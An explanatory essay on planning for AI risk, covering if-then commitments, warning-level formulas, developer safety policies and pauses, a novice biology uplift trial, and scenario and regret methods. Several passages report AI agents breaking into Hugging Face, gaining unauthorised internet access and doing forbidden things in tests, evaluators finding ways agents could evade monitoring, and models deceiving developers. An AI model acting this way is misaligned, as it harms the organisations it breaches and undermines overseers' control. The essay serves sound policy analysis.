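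People who disagree about AI can still agree on such a promise, because someone who expects a dangerous capability next year also expects the safeguards then, while someone who thinks the capability will never come expects the promise to require little more than regular testing. Karnofsky (2024) defends the idea partly on these grounds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

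In May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that had published one.

### The five parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a commitment about chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make these weapons, but an AI that could replace an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the AI. The commitment has five parts.

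1. The capability: the AI can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. The test, which shows how close a model is to that capability.
3. The safeguard: determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse.
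4. The judge, who decides whether a model has crossed the line and whether the safeguard is good enough. Under the first policies, companies judged themselves, reported to their boards and planned outside audits. Karnofsky thinks that in the long run the system will need qualified auditors and regulation.
5. The fallback: if the safeguard isn't ready, the developer doesn't release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show that the capability is near.

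The test is the hardest part to get right. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make a weapon, some with the AI and some without, but nobody could allow that. Researchers can substitute a harmless task, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future AI and advise novices by text message, to find out which steps are hardest and whether expert advice helps at all.

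Most developers use a much cheaper test, a set of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the work, so a model that does badly is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may still be useless as an adviser. Testers can also miss an ability that better prompts or extra tools would bring out, or mistake memorised answers for skill.

Organisations outside the AI industry can use the same five parts. Our hospital group might write: "If a government testing body reports that an AI has taken over a simulated hospital network without human help, we will make offline copies of all patient records. The medical director decides whether a report counts. Until the copies are ready, we will disconnect every system we can manage without." The plan's weakness is that copying the records takes time. If it takes six months, the group should act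 on an earlier, less alarming result.

### How early the warning has to come

Take a capability that doubles every four months, a developer that tests for it every two months, and a safeguard that takes six months to build. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level the day after a test. Two months go by before the next test, and another six before the safeguard works. That makes eight months, or two doublings, so the model is then four times as capable as it was at the warning level. The warning must therefore sound at a quarter of the dangerous level. In general,

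warning level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((time between tests + lead time) ÷ doubling time)

If the danger begins at a time horizon of 80 hours, the developer has to start building the safeguard at 20 hours.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Lead time | Warning level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | 25% |
| 8 months | 2 months | 6 months | 50% |
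| 3 months | 2 months | 6 months | 16% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 13% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 12 months | 9% |
| 4 months | 2 months | none | 71% |

The last row applies to a developer that has already built the safeguard, or that will stop development as soon as the warning comes and not resume until the safeguard works. Any other developer needs a much earlier warning.

The formula assumes steady growth and exact measurements. If the measured time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler found for METR's data, the warning level in the example should fall from 20 hours to about 9. On average, the model passes the warning level halfway between tests, so even with exact measurements the safeguard would be ready about a month early. Lowering the warning level to allow for error adds nearly five months, during which the developer and its users put up with a safeguard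 they may not need.

Anthropic built a margin of this kind into its first policy, in 2023. The company measured progress in effective compute, tested after every fourfold increase, and aimed to set the warning level at a sixth of the level that worried it. In the worst case, effective compute would pass the warning level just after one test and grow fourfold before the next, leaving a margin of only 1.5 times. If effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, that remaining margin lasts about two months. A safeguard with a lead time of six months would then be four months late, so the margin was large enough only because Anthropic had also promised to pause training until its safeguards were ready.

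### Shown, or not ruled out

Test results are often unclear, so a commitment has to cover that case. One rule is to act when a test shows a dangerous capability. A stricter rule is to act unless the developer can rule the capability out. In a hypothetical comparison of the two rules, 1,000 models are tested and 200 of them have the capability.

| Test result | Models with the capability | Models without it |
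|---|---|---|
| Shows the capability | 100 | 16 |
| Unclear | 90 | 304 |
| Rules it out | 10 | 480 |

A developer that waits for the capability to show before adding safeguards puts them on 116 models and misses 100 of the 200 dangerous models. If it instead adds safeguards unless it can rule the capability out, it puts them on 510 models and misses only 10 dangerous ones, but 320 of the 510 are false alarms. The two rules differ only on the 394 unclear cases, of which 90, or 23%, are dangerous. Under the cost-loss model, the second rule is better if the action threshold for the safeguard is below 23%.

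The stricter rule tends to cover more models as AI improves. Developers can use a set of questions to rule out a capability only if the model does badly on them. When every new model does well, the result is always unclear, and the rule applies to all of them until somebody designs a harder test. Karnofsky expects that nobody will ever be able to rule out such a capability completely, so developers that adopt the stricter rule have to say how much evidence is enough.

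### Precautions without proof

Anthropic's rule requires stronger protections unless the company has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires defences against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government.

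Anthropic allowed for the lead time by starting to put the stricter standard in place when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need it, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). If the company had waited for an unclear result on Opus 4, it would have had to delay the release or release the model without the protections.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. It rated the system "High" for biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" for cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

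OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra faster, in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top of its scale. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, based on its own assessment, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

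OpenAI gave its first "Critical" cyber rating less than seven months after its first "High" one. If a developer had started building the "Critical" safeguards on the day of the "High" rating and needed eight months, it would have finished more than a month too late.

OpenAI's first policy, from 2023, barred the company from developing a model further if it was still "Critical" with its safeguards in place. The limited release of Astra doesn't necessarily break that rule, since OpenAI could argue that its restrictions reduce the remaining risk, and it has since revised the policy. But it is hard for outsiders to check how well the restrictions work.

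### The trial with 153 novices

For biology, the best public evidence on whether the 2025 precautions were necessary comes from the Active Site trial whose results biosecurity experts had tried to forecast. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025.

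The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. In the group with AI, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the other group. The AI models gave no significant help.

This result is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision because the participants could use Claude Opus 4 without its safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. They had roughly the help novices would have had if Anthropic had released the model without those filters.

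It is weak evidence, though, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A planner who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%, because the trial would have missed a doubling 64% of the time. For a tripling, the same calculation lowers 50% to about 22%.

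The more detailed results suggest a small benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate is 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

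The trial's rate of 5.2% is below Karnofsky's 10% threshold, and the trial tested only part of what an attacker would have to do, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps. But with only 77 people, the true rate could be anything from about 2% to 13%. Karnofsky's attacker also has six months, while the participants had eight weeks of half-days.

So the precaution was probably a false alarm for novices using mid-2025 models. It was not a mistake, though, because Anthropic acted before the trial began, when it could not rule the capability out, and even this trial can't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. About 40% of the participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube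 as the most helpful resource. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists.

A trial like this is too slow to provide the warning. The paper appeared almost eight months after the first session. If a capability doubles every four months, that delay alone uses up nearly all of the fourfold margin calculated above. The trial is still useful because it shows how much good answers to test questions overstate the help a beginner gets, so developers can set their warning levels on quick tests more sensibly.

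### Promises that changed

An if-then commitment is useful to other people only if the company keeps it. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next standard up, by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition of ASL-4, although the company was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked. The company may well have followed its current policy, but that doesn't help anyone who had relied on the old one.

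Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge it had held since 2023 to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The new policy relies more on a public roadmap of dated goals. One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around Anthropic's filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October. The public can at least see whether such a goal is late. But the dates don't depend on what the models can do, so a developer can meet every goal and still lack a safeguard when a model gains a dangerous capability.

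A serious argument for the change is that if one developer pauses and a less careful rival overtakes it, the public may be no safer. Karnofsky accepts escape clauses for this reason and cites wording from METR that lets a developer continue if others are pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models and it has tried everything else. The developer must then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe, and press for limits on every developer, including itself.

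The argument against the change is that leading developers are usually close together, so a pledge that lapses in a close race will lapse when people need it most. A company that withdraws a promise to pause should also lower its warning levels at the same time. In the example with a six-month safeguard, a developer that will pause for as long as necessary can set its warning at 71% of the dangerous level. One that will pause only for the length of a two-month lead has to set it at 35%, and one with no lead at 25%. Karnofsky had cautioned in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

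*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that commitments written in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI seemed to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The paper proposes that companies act as if they had made those commitments.

The complaint shows how easily people get used to a warning sign after it appears. It is weaker as a rule for companies, because nobody agreed to these promises in 2020, and a critic writing them now can choose thresholds that AI has already met. Some of those thresholds might also have been poor measures of danger. It is better to write the threshold down early and record the reason for any later change.

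### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with stronger barriers in place, and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

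Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported tests in which models did things that their developers had not planned or had forbidden. The consequences have not been serious so far, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. California has nevertheless sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

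OpenAI's summer pause came after the break-in. A working commitment would have stopped the tests before the break-in happened. The early policies covered dangerous behaviour by the AI itself, but their most detailed safeguards were against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. These agents did their damage during testing, before any release, so a safeguard that a company switches on at launch couldn't have prevented it.

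OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. The delay covered one model rather than the whole series, since users were already reporting problems with GPT-6.2 Astra by the same date.

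Outside evaluators now have more access to OpenAI, but OpenAI still makes the decisions. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found ways agents could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but as of October the two groups had not verified this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from the reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

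At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next one by six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. No new incident prompted these steps. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei called the delay proactive. He has said the company will extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress.

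This is the better order of events, but Anthropic itself decides whether it is "satisfied", with no fixed test. Six weeks would also be only a quarter of the time needed for a safeguard that takes six months to build. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of development by mid-January, which may add some of the missing parts.

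Both companies now want rules that would bind their rivals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and govern the overall pace of development. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

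In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity together with other tests, but doesn't specify a number for any threshold or who would enforce it. Because perplexity is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear, a model could cross a threshold well before or well after it becomes dangerous.

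A hospital group can't make an AI company keep its promises, but it can account for the chance of a broken promise when it estimates its own risk. If the group thinks there is a 60% chance that developers will have their safeguards in place when the hacking capability arrives, and expects those safeguards to stop 80% of attacks, its estimated risk falls by 48%. A 3% chance of an attack becomes about 1.6%, which is still above the 1% at which the group's own preparations are worth their cost.

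## Rehearsing scenarios and choosing measures that hold up in several

An if-then commitment depends on a capability that somebody can test for. Testers can check whether an AI can hack a simulated hospital network, but no test will show in advance that AI is about to halve the number of jobs for new graduates, because the number of jobs depends on wages, laws and employers' habits as much as on what AI can do.

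Even a clear test result may not lead anyone to act. AI systems have passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that were meant to last for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that RAND published in April 2026, notes that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones. The review therefore warns against treating milestones, such as AI largely automating more than half of AI research, as trip wires for an automatic response, though they can still be a reason to revisit a plan. Without a trip wire, a planner can ask which measures would help in several different futures.

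### Building a set of scenarios

A scenario is a detailed story about one possible future. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, written for officials who want to test their policies. Scenario planning has four steps.

1. Pick the uncertainties that matter. The office chose six: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it replaces, and how far countries cooperate.
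2. Combine them into a few distinct futures.
3. Ask what each future would demand.
4. List early signs of each.

The second step takes the most judgment. For its first scenarios, in 2023, the office gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose five. Different experts would probably have chosen a different five. In 2026 the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty, to distinguish how widely people use AI from how AI affects employment. CFG, a European think tank that built its own AI scenarios with similar tools, says its method may not suit other studies.

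The office leaves the third and fourth steps to each government department. The last two columns of the table are examples of what our hospital group might write.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | What it might demand | Possible early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, and few organisations let AI act alone | A way out of contracts that assumed rapid improvement | Time horizons double more slowly for a year |
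| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and attackers outpace defenders | Offline records and drills | Downloadable models catch up |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people still supervise it and new jobs appear | Staff who can cope when the AI fails | AI use rises while employment holds steady |
| Transformation Economy | AI has replaced many office workers, and two American companies dominate the market | A second supplier | Firms stop hiring junior staff |
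| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and secretly resists control | Essential services that run without AI | AI does most AI research |

Being able to work without computers or AI helps in at least three of the five futures, so the hospital group can start there without deciding which future is most likely.

A planner who leaves out the awkward scenarios makes the test too easy. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to know how the health system would use very capable AI, so it used only three scenarios that assume it: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This left out Slow Burn, in which hospitals might pay for AI tools that never become good enough, and Open Frontier, in which criminals use downloadable models to attack hospitals.

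Scenarios also go out of date. In both of the office's slow futures, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that would take a person days. The office published them in June 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra could already do tasks that would take a person about a working week, though it succeeded only about half the time. The office assumes more reliable systems than that, so the slow futures are still possible, but they are no longer very slow. The first set took about two years to reach the public. A planner should check the starting point of either set before using its scenarios.

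### What the RAND review finds missing

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains why AGI forecasts aren't yet good enough for planners to rely on a single forecast instead of several scenarios, as some would prefer. Most of the influential models come from one person or a small team, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce their results or look for coding errors. titotal's work on the AI 2027 model helped move one median date by more than two years, which suggests how much such checks might find.

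The measurements also have flaws. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation, but chipmakers turned it into a shared schedule because any company that fell behind it would lose to its rivals. A widely believed date for AGI could similarly bring AGI closer by attracting money and researchers, or it could provoke regulation that delays AGI.

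The review sorts measures by how much they depend on timing. Expertise in government, independent testing of AI models and better monitoring are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules that start next year make sense only if AGI comes soon. Help for people who lose their jobs can wait until job losses appear in the statistics, but the system that delivers it has to be started earlier because setting it up takes years of legislation and administration.

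This is sensible, though a measure useful in every future can still cost too much. The review concedes that money spent on speculative futures cannot go to present problems, and that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones. RAND also names itself among the organisations that test AI models, so it has an interest in more funding for such tests. Language models drafted most of the review's text, though the researchers report that they checked every citation and removed some to papers that did not exist.

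### Finding where a plan fails

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making, a method for choosing when people can't agree on probabilities. The planner starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails, instead of finding the best plan for the most likely future.

1. List the options, the uncertainties and what would count as failure.
2. Calculate how each option performs in many futures, often hundreds or thousands, with different values for the uncertainties.
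3. Find what the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.
5. Prefer a plan that does tolerably in most futures to one that is excellent in a few and terrible in others.

RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly in futures where the climate became drier, less water came from other regions, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could see what it should watch without having to agree on a climate forecast.

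The hospital group can do a small version of this by hand to decide whether to spend $2 million preparing for an attack that would cost it $500 million. The group is unsure how likely an attack is and how much of the loss preparing would avoid, so the table shows the average gain or loss from preparing, in millions of dollars, for different values of each.

| Chance of an attack | Avoids 10% of the loss | Avoids 40% | Avoids 80% |
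|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −1.9 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 1% | −1.5 | 0 | +2 |
| 3% | −0.5 | +4 | +10 |
| 10% | +3 | +18 | +38 |

Preparing loses money in five of the twelve futures and gains in six. The group chose which rows and columns to include, so these counts don't mean that preparing has an even chance of paying off. The table is more useful for finding the plan's weak points. If preparing avoids only 10% of the loss, it doesn't pay even at a 3% chance of an attack. Nobody can measure the chance of an attack very well, but the group can learn more about how much of the loss preparing would avoid by running one ward without computers for a day before it spends the $2 million.

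### A regret table

Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost in the same future. Suppose a government can wait, build general capacity (by hiring technical staff, testing AI models and helping hospitals and power companies recover from attacks), or restrict AI development now. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including both spending and harm.

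| Option | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 200 |
| Build capacity | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Restrict now | 60 | 50 | 70 |

Each option's regret is its cost minus the lowest cost in the same column. If progress is fast, restricting is cheapest at $70 billion, so a government that waited would have a regret of $130 billion.

| Option | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
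|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 130 | 130 |
| Build capacity | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Restrict now | 60 | 35 | 0 | 60 |

A common rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is building capacity. This rule doesn't use probabilities, but taking them into account can change which option is best. The next table shows the average cost of each option under three sets of probabilities.

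| Chance of slow, steady and fast progress | Wait | Build capacity | Restrict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | **5** | 7 | 59 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 55 | **29** | 57 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 146 | 74 | **65** |

Someone who is almost sure that progress will be slow should wait, and someone who strongly expects fast progress should restrict. For a wide range of beliefs in between, building capacity has the lowest expected loss. If slow and steady progress are equally likely, it remains the best option until the chance of fast progress passes 60%. Two ministers who put that chance at 5% and 50% could therefore both choose to build capacity, despite disagreeing about the forecast.

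Under the largest-regret rule, adding an option the government would not choose can change which of the other options it does choose. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option, halting AI development worldwide, which costs $150 billion if progress would have been slow or steady and $10 billion if it would have been fast. The lowest cost in the fast future is now $10 billion, so the largest regret for building capacity rises from $30 billion to $90 billion, while the largest regret for restricting stays at $60 billion. The rule now favours restricting, even though building and restricting cost the same as before. Average costs don't have this problem, so a planner who has even rough probabilities should calculate both the average cost and the largest regret.

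The case for restricting in this example depends on the $70 billion cost in the fast future, which assumes that the restrictions work. If they had no effect and the cost were $200 billion, building capacity would be cheaper in all three futures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives a reason to doubt that restrictions would work. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though such weapons depend on enriched uranium. Governments would probably find it harder to control a file that people can copy.

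### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise can show how people might behave under pressure, which a table of costs can't. Participants act out a crisis and decide what to do as it unfolds. RAND runs a large series of these exercises on advanced AI. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners.

The participants play senior members of the US National Security Council, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion of a crisis that is also a sign of much more powerful AI to come. The group works out what the crisis means for the country, discusses courses of action that their staff have prepared, and recommends one to the president. RAND ran one of these scenarios, about a robot insurgency, four times. After another exercise, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*,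 proposed that the government monitor the spread of dangerous AI and improve its early warning of disease outbreaks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, summarise a similar workshop that a think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister.

Exercises can show how much a decision depends on the briefing. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's 2024 exercises, in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A planner could run the same exercise with two groups and give each a different definition. If the groups reach opposite conclusions, the planner needs to work on the definition before the policy.

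Evidence that exercises improve later decisions is scarce. Girven, who works on the RAND series, says the aim is preparedness and that each run adds data on how people reason about AGI. But a record of what people did in an exercise can't show whether the practice will help them in a real crisis. To find out, someone would have to compare participants with similar officials who did not take part.

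Weaknesses found in a rehearsal may go unfixed. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. When Covid arrived a little over three years later, the government had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations. A hospital group that rehearses a cyberattack should therefore decide who will fix each problem, and by when, before everyone goes home.

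### The adaptation buffer

Defenders may get some warning of AI misuse, because the best models usually appear first inside a few companies and take time to be matched elsewhere. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She wants governments to use it to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society needs to adapt to AI as well as limit what it can do.

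Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best AI and a fixed level of ability. Building the best model costs more each year, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But once a model can help a beginner attack a power grid, the cost of matching that model falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within only a couple of years. A government that wanted to stop such models from spreading for good would have to watch a growing number of people, and its efforts would become less effective over time.

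She gives examples of what defenders could do in the meantime:

- They could warn power and water companies about the attacks to expect and help them change their security.
- They could use the newest models to build defensive software before attackers have models as good.
- They could plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack.
- Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve the monitoring of disease.

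Much of this requires no AI at all.

The length of the buffer is uncertain. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. It also found that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. These estimates are more than a year old and are based on general benchmarks, so the lag for hacking or biology could differ. The Government Office for Science uses a lag of about 18 months in its Transformation Economy scenario, but that is an assumption made for the story.

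A three-month lag is too short for many preparations. If the hospital group needs six months to make offline copies and starts when the first model shows the capability, it will finish three months after anyone can download a similar one. A good forecast could let it start six months earlier and finish three months before that download is available. Starting early is one of Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer. The other is to delay wide access, as OpenAI did when it gave only a few testers Astra's full hacking abilities.

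An early forecast can also be wrong. Toner thought people could already clearly foresee AI helping novices make known pathogens. The later trial with 153 novices found no significant help from mid-2025 models. Her advice to start preparing was still reasonable, because disease monitoring and protective equipment are useful in a natural outbreak too.

Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several dangers might arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

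### What can wait for better AI

Defenders will have better AI in the future too, which might be a reason to leave some problems for later. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force governments to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons or about AI systems whose welfare might matter. Aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and does what they intend, could help with some of these decisions. Forethought's summary of the paper gives two reasons not to wait for it:

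1. The problem will arrive before the help does.
2. The solution is possible only if people begin beforehand. Examples are an agreement to share power after AGI arrives and the reform of slow institutions.

Slow institutions can make it a mistake to wait for better AI. Suppose a new safety law would take 24 months, and AI that makes such work four times as fast will be available in 12. A government that waits for the AI will finish in 12 + 24/4 = 18 months, six months sooner than if it starts now. But if 18 of the 24 months are for public consultation and votes that AI can't shorten, waiting takes 12 + 18 + 6/4 = 31.5 months, so the government should start now.

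One objection to relying on this test is that the help may come much later than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. LEAP's median expert puts AGI in 2050, so a problem that a government sets aside in 2026 could stay unsolved for 24 years. Whoever controls the AI might also use it for something else, and the government might not be able to tell whether the AI's advice is trustworthy. A planner who decides to wait should set a date to reconsider.

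One drawback of starting early is that people know less now than they will later. An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will be ahead, but the eventual leader will have a strong reason to break it. Such an agreement may still have value, but somebody has to explain how it would be enforced.

### When a story starts to feel likely

The main danger of scenario planning is that a vivid story comes to feel probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional analysts at a forecasting conference. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations were to both happen that year. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high (0.47%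 against 0.14%). Two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but the invasion gave the analysts a cause they could picture for the suspension.

Each of the British AI scenarios combines outcomes for six uncertainties. Even if each outcome had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario would have only about a 12% chance. The Government Office for Science says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, and it deliberately gives no probabilities. Without them, a reader may assume that each of the five scenarios has a one-in-five chance, or give most of the weight to the one she remembers best. Readers can also misjudge the probability of a single story such as *AI 2027*, even though its early predictions were fairly accurate.

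Rehearsing one scenario can also make people neglect others. British planners had concentrated on flu for years, and the official Covid inquiry later found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A government that rehearses only an AI-assisted cyberattack could be just as unready for a sudden loss of office jobs.

A planner can catch some of this by asking participants for the probability of each main claim before anyone drafts a story about it, and again after the exercise. If the probabilities have gone up and nobody can point to new evidence, she should use the earlier ones.
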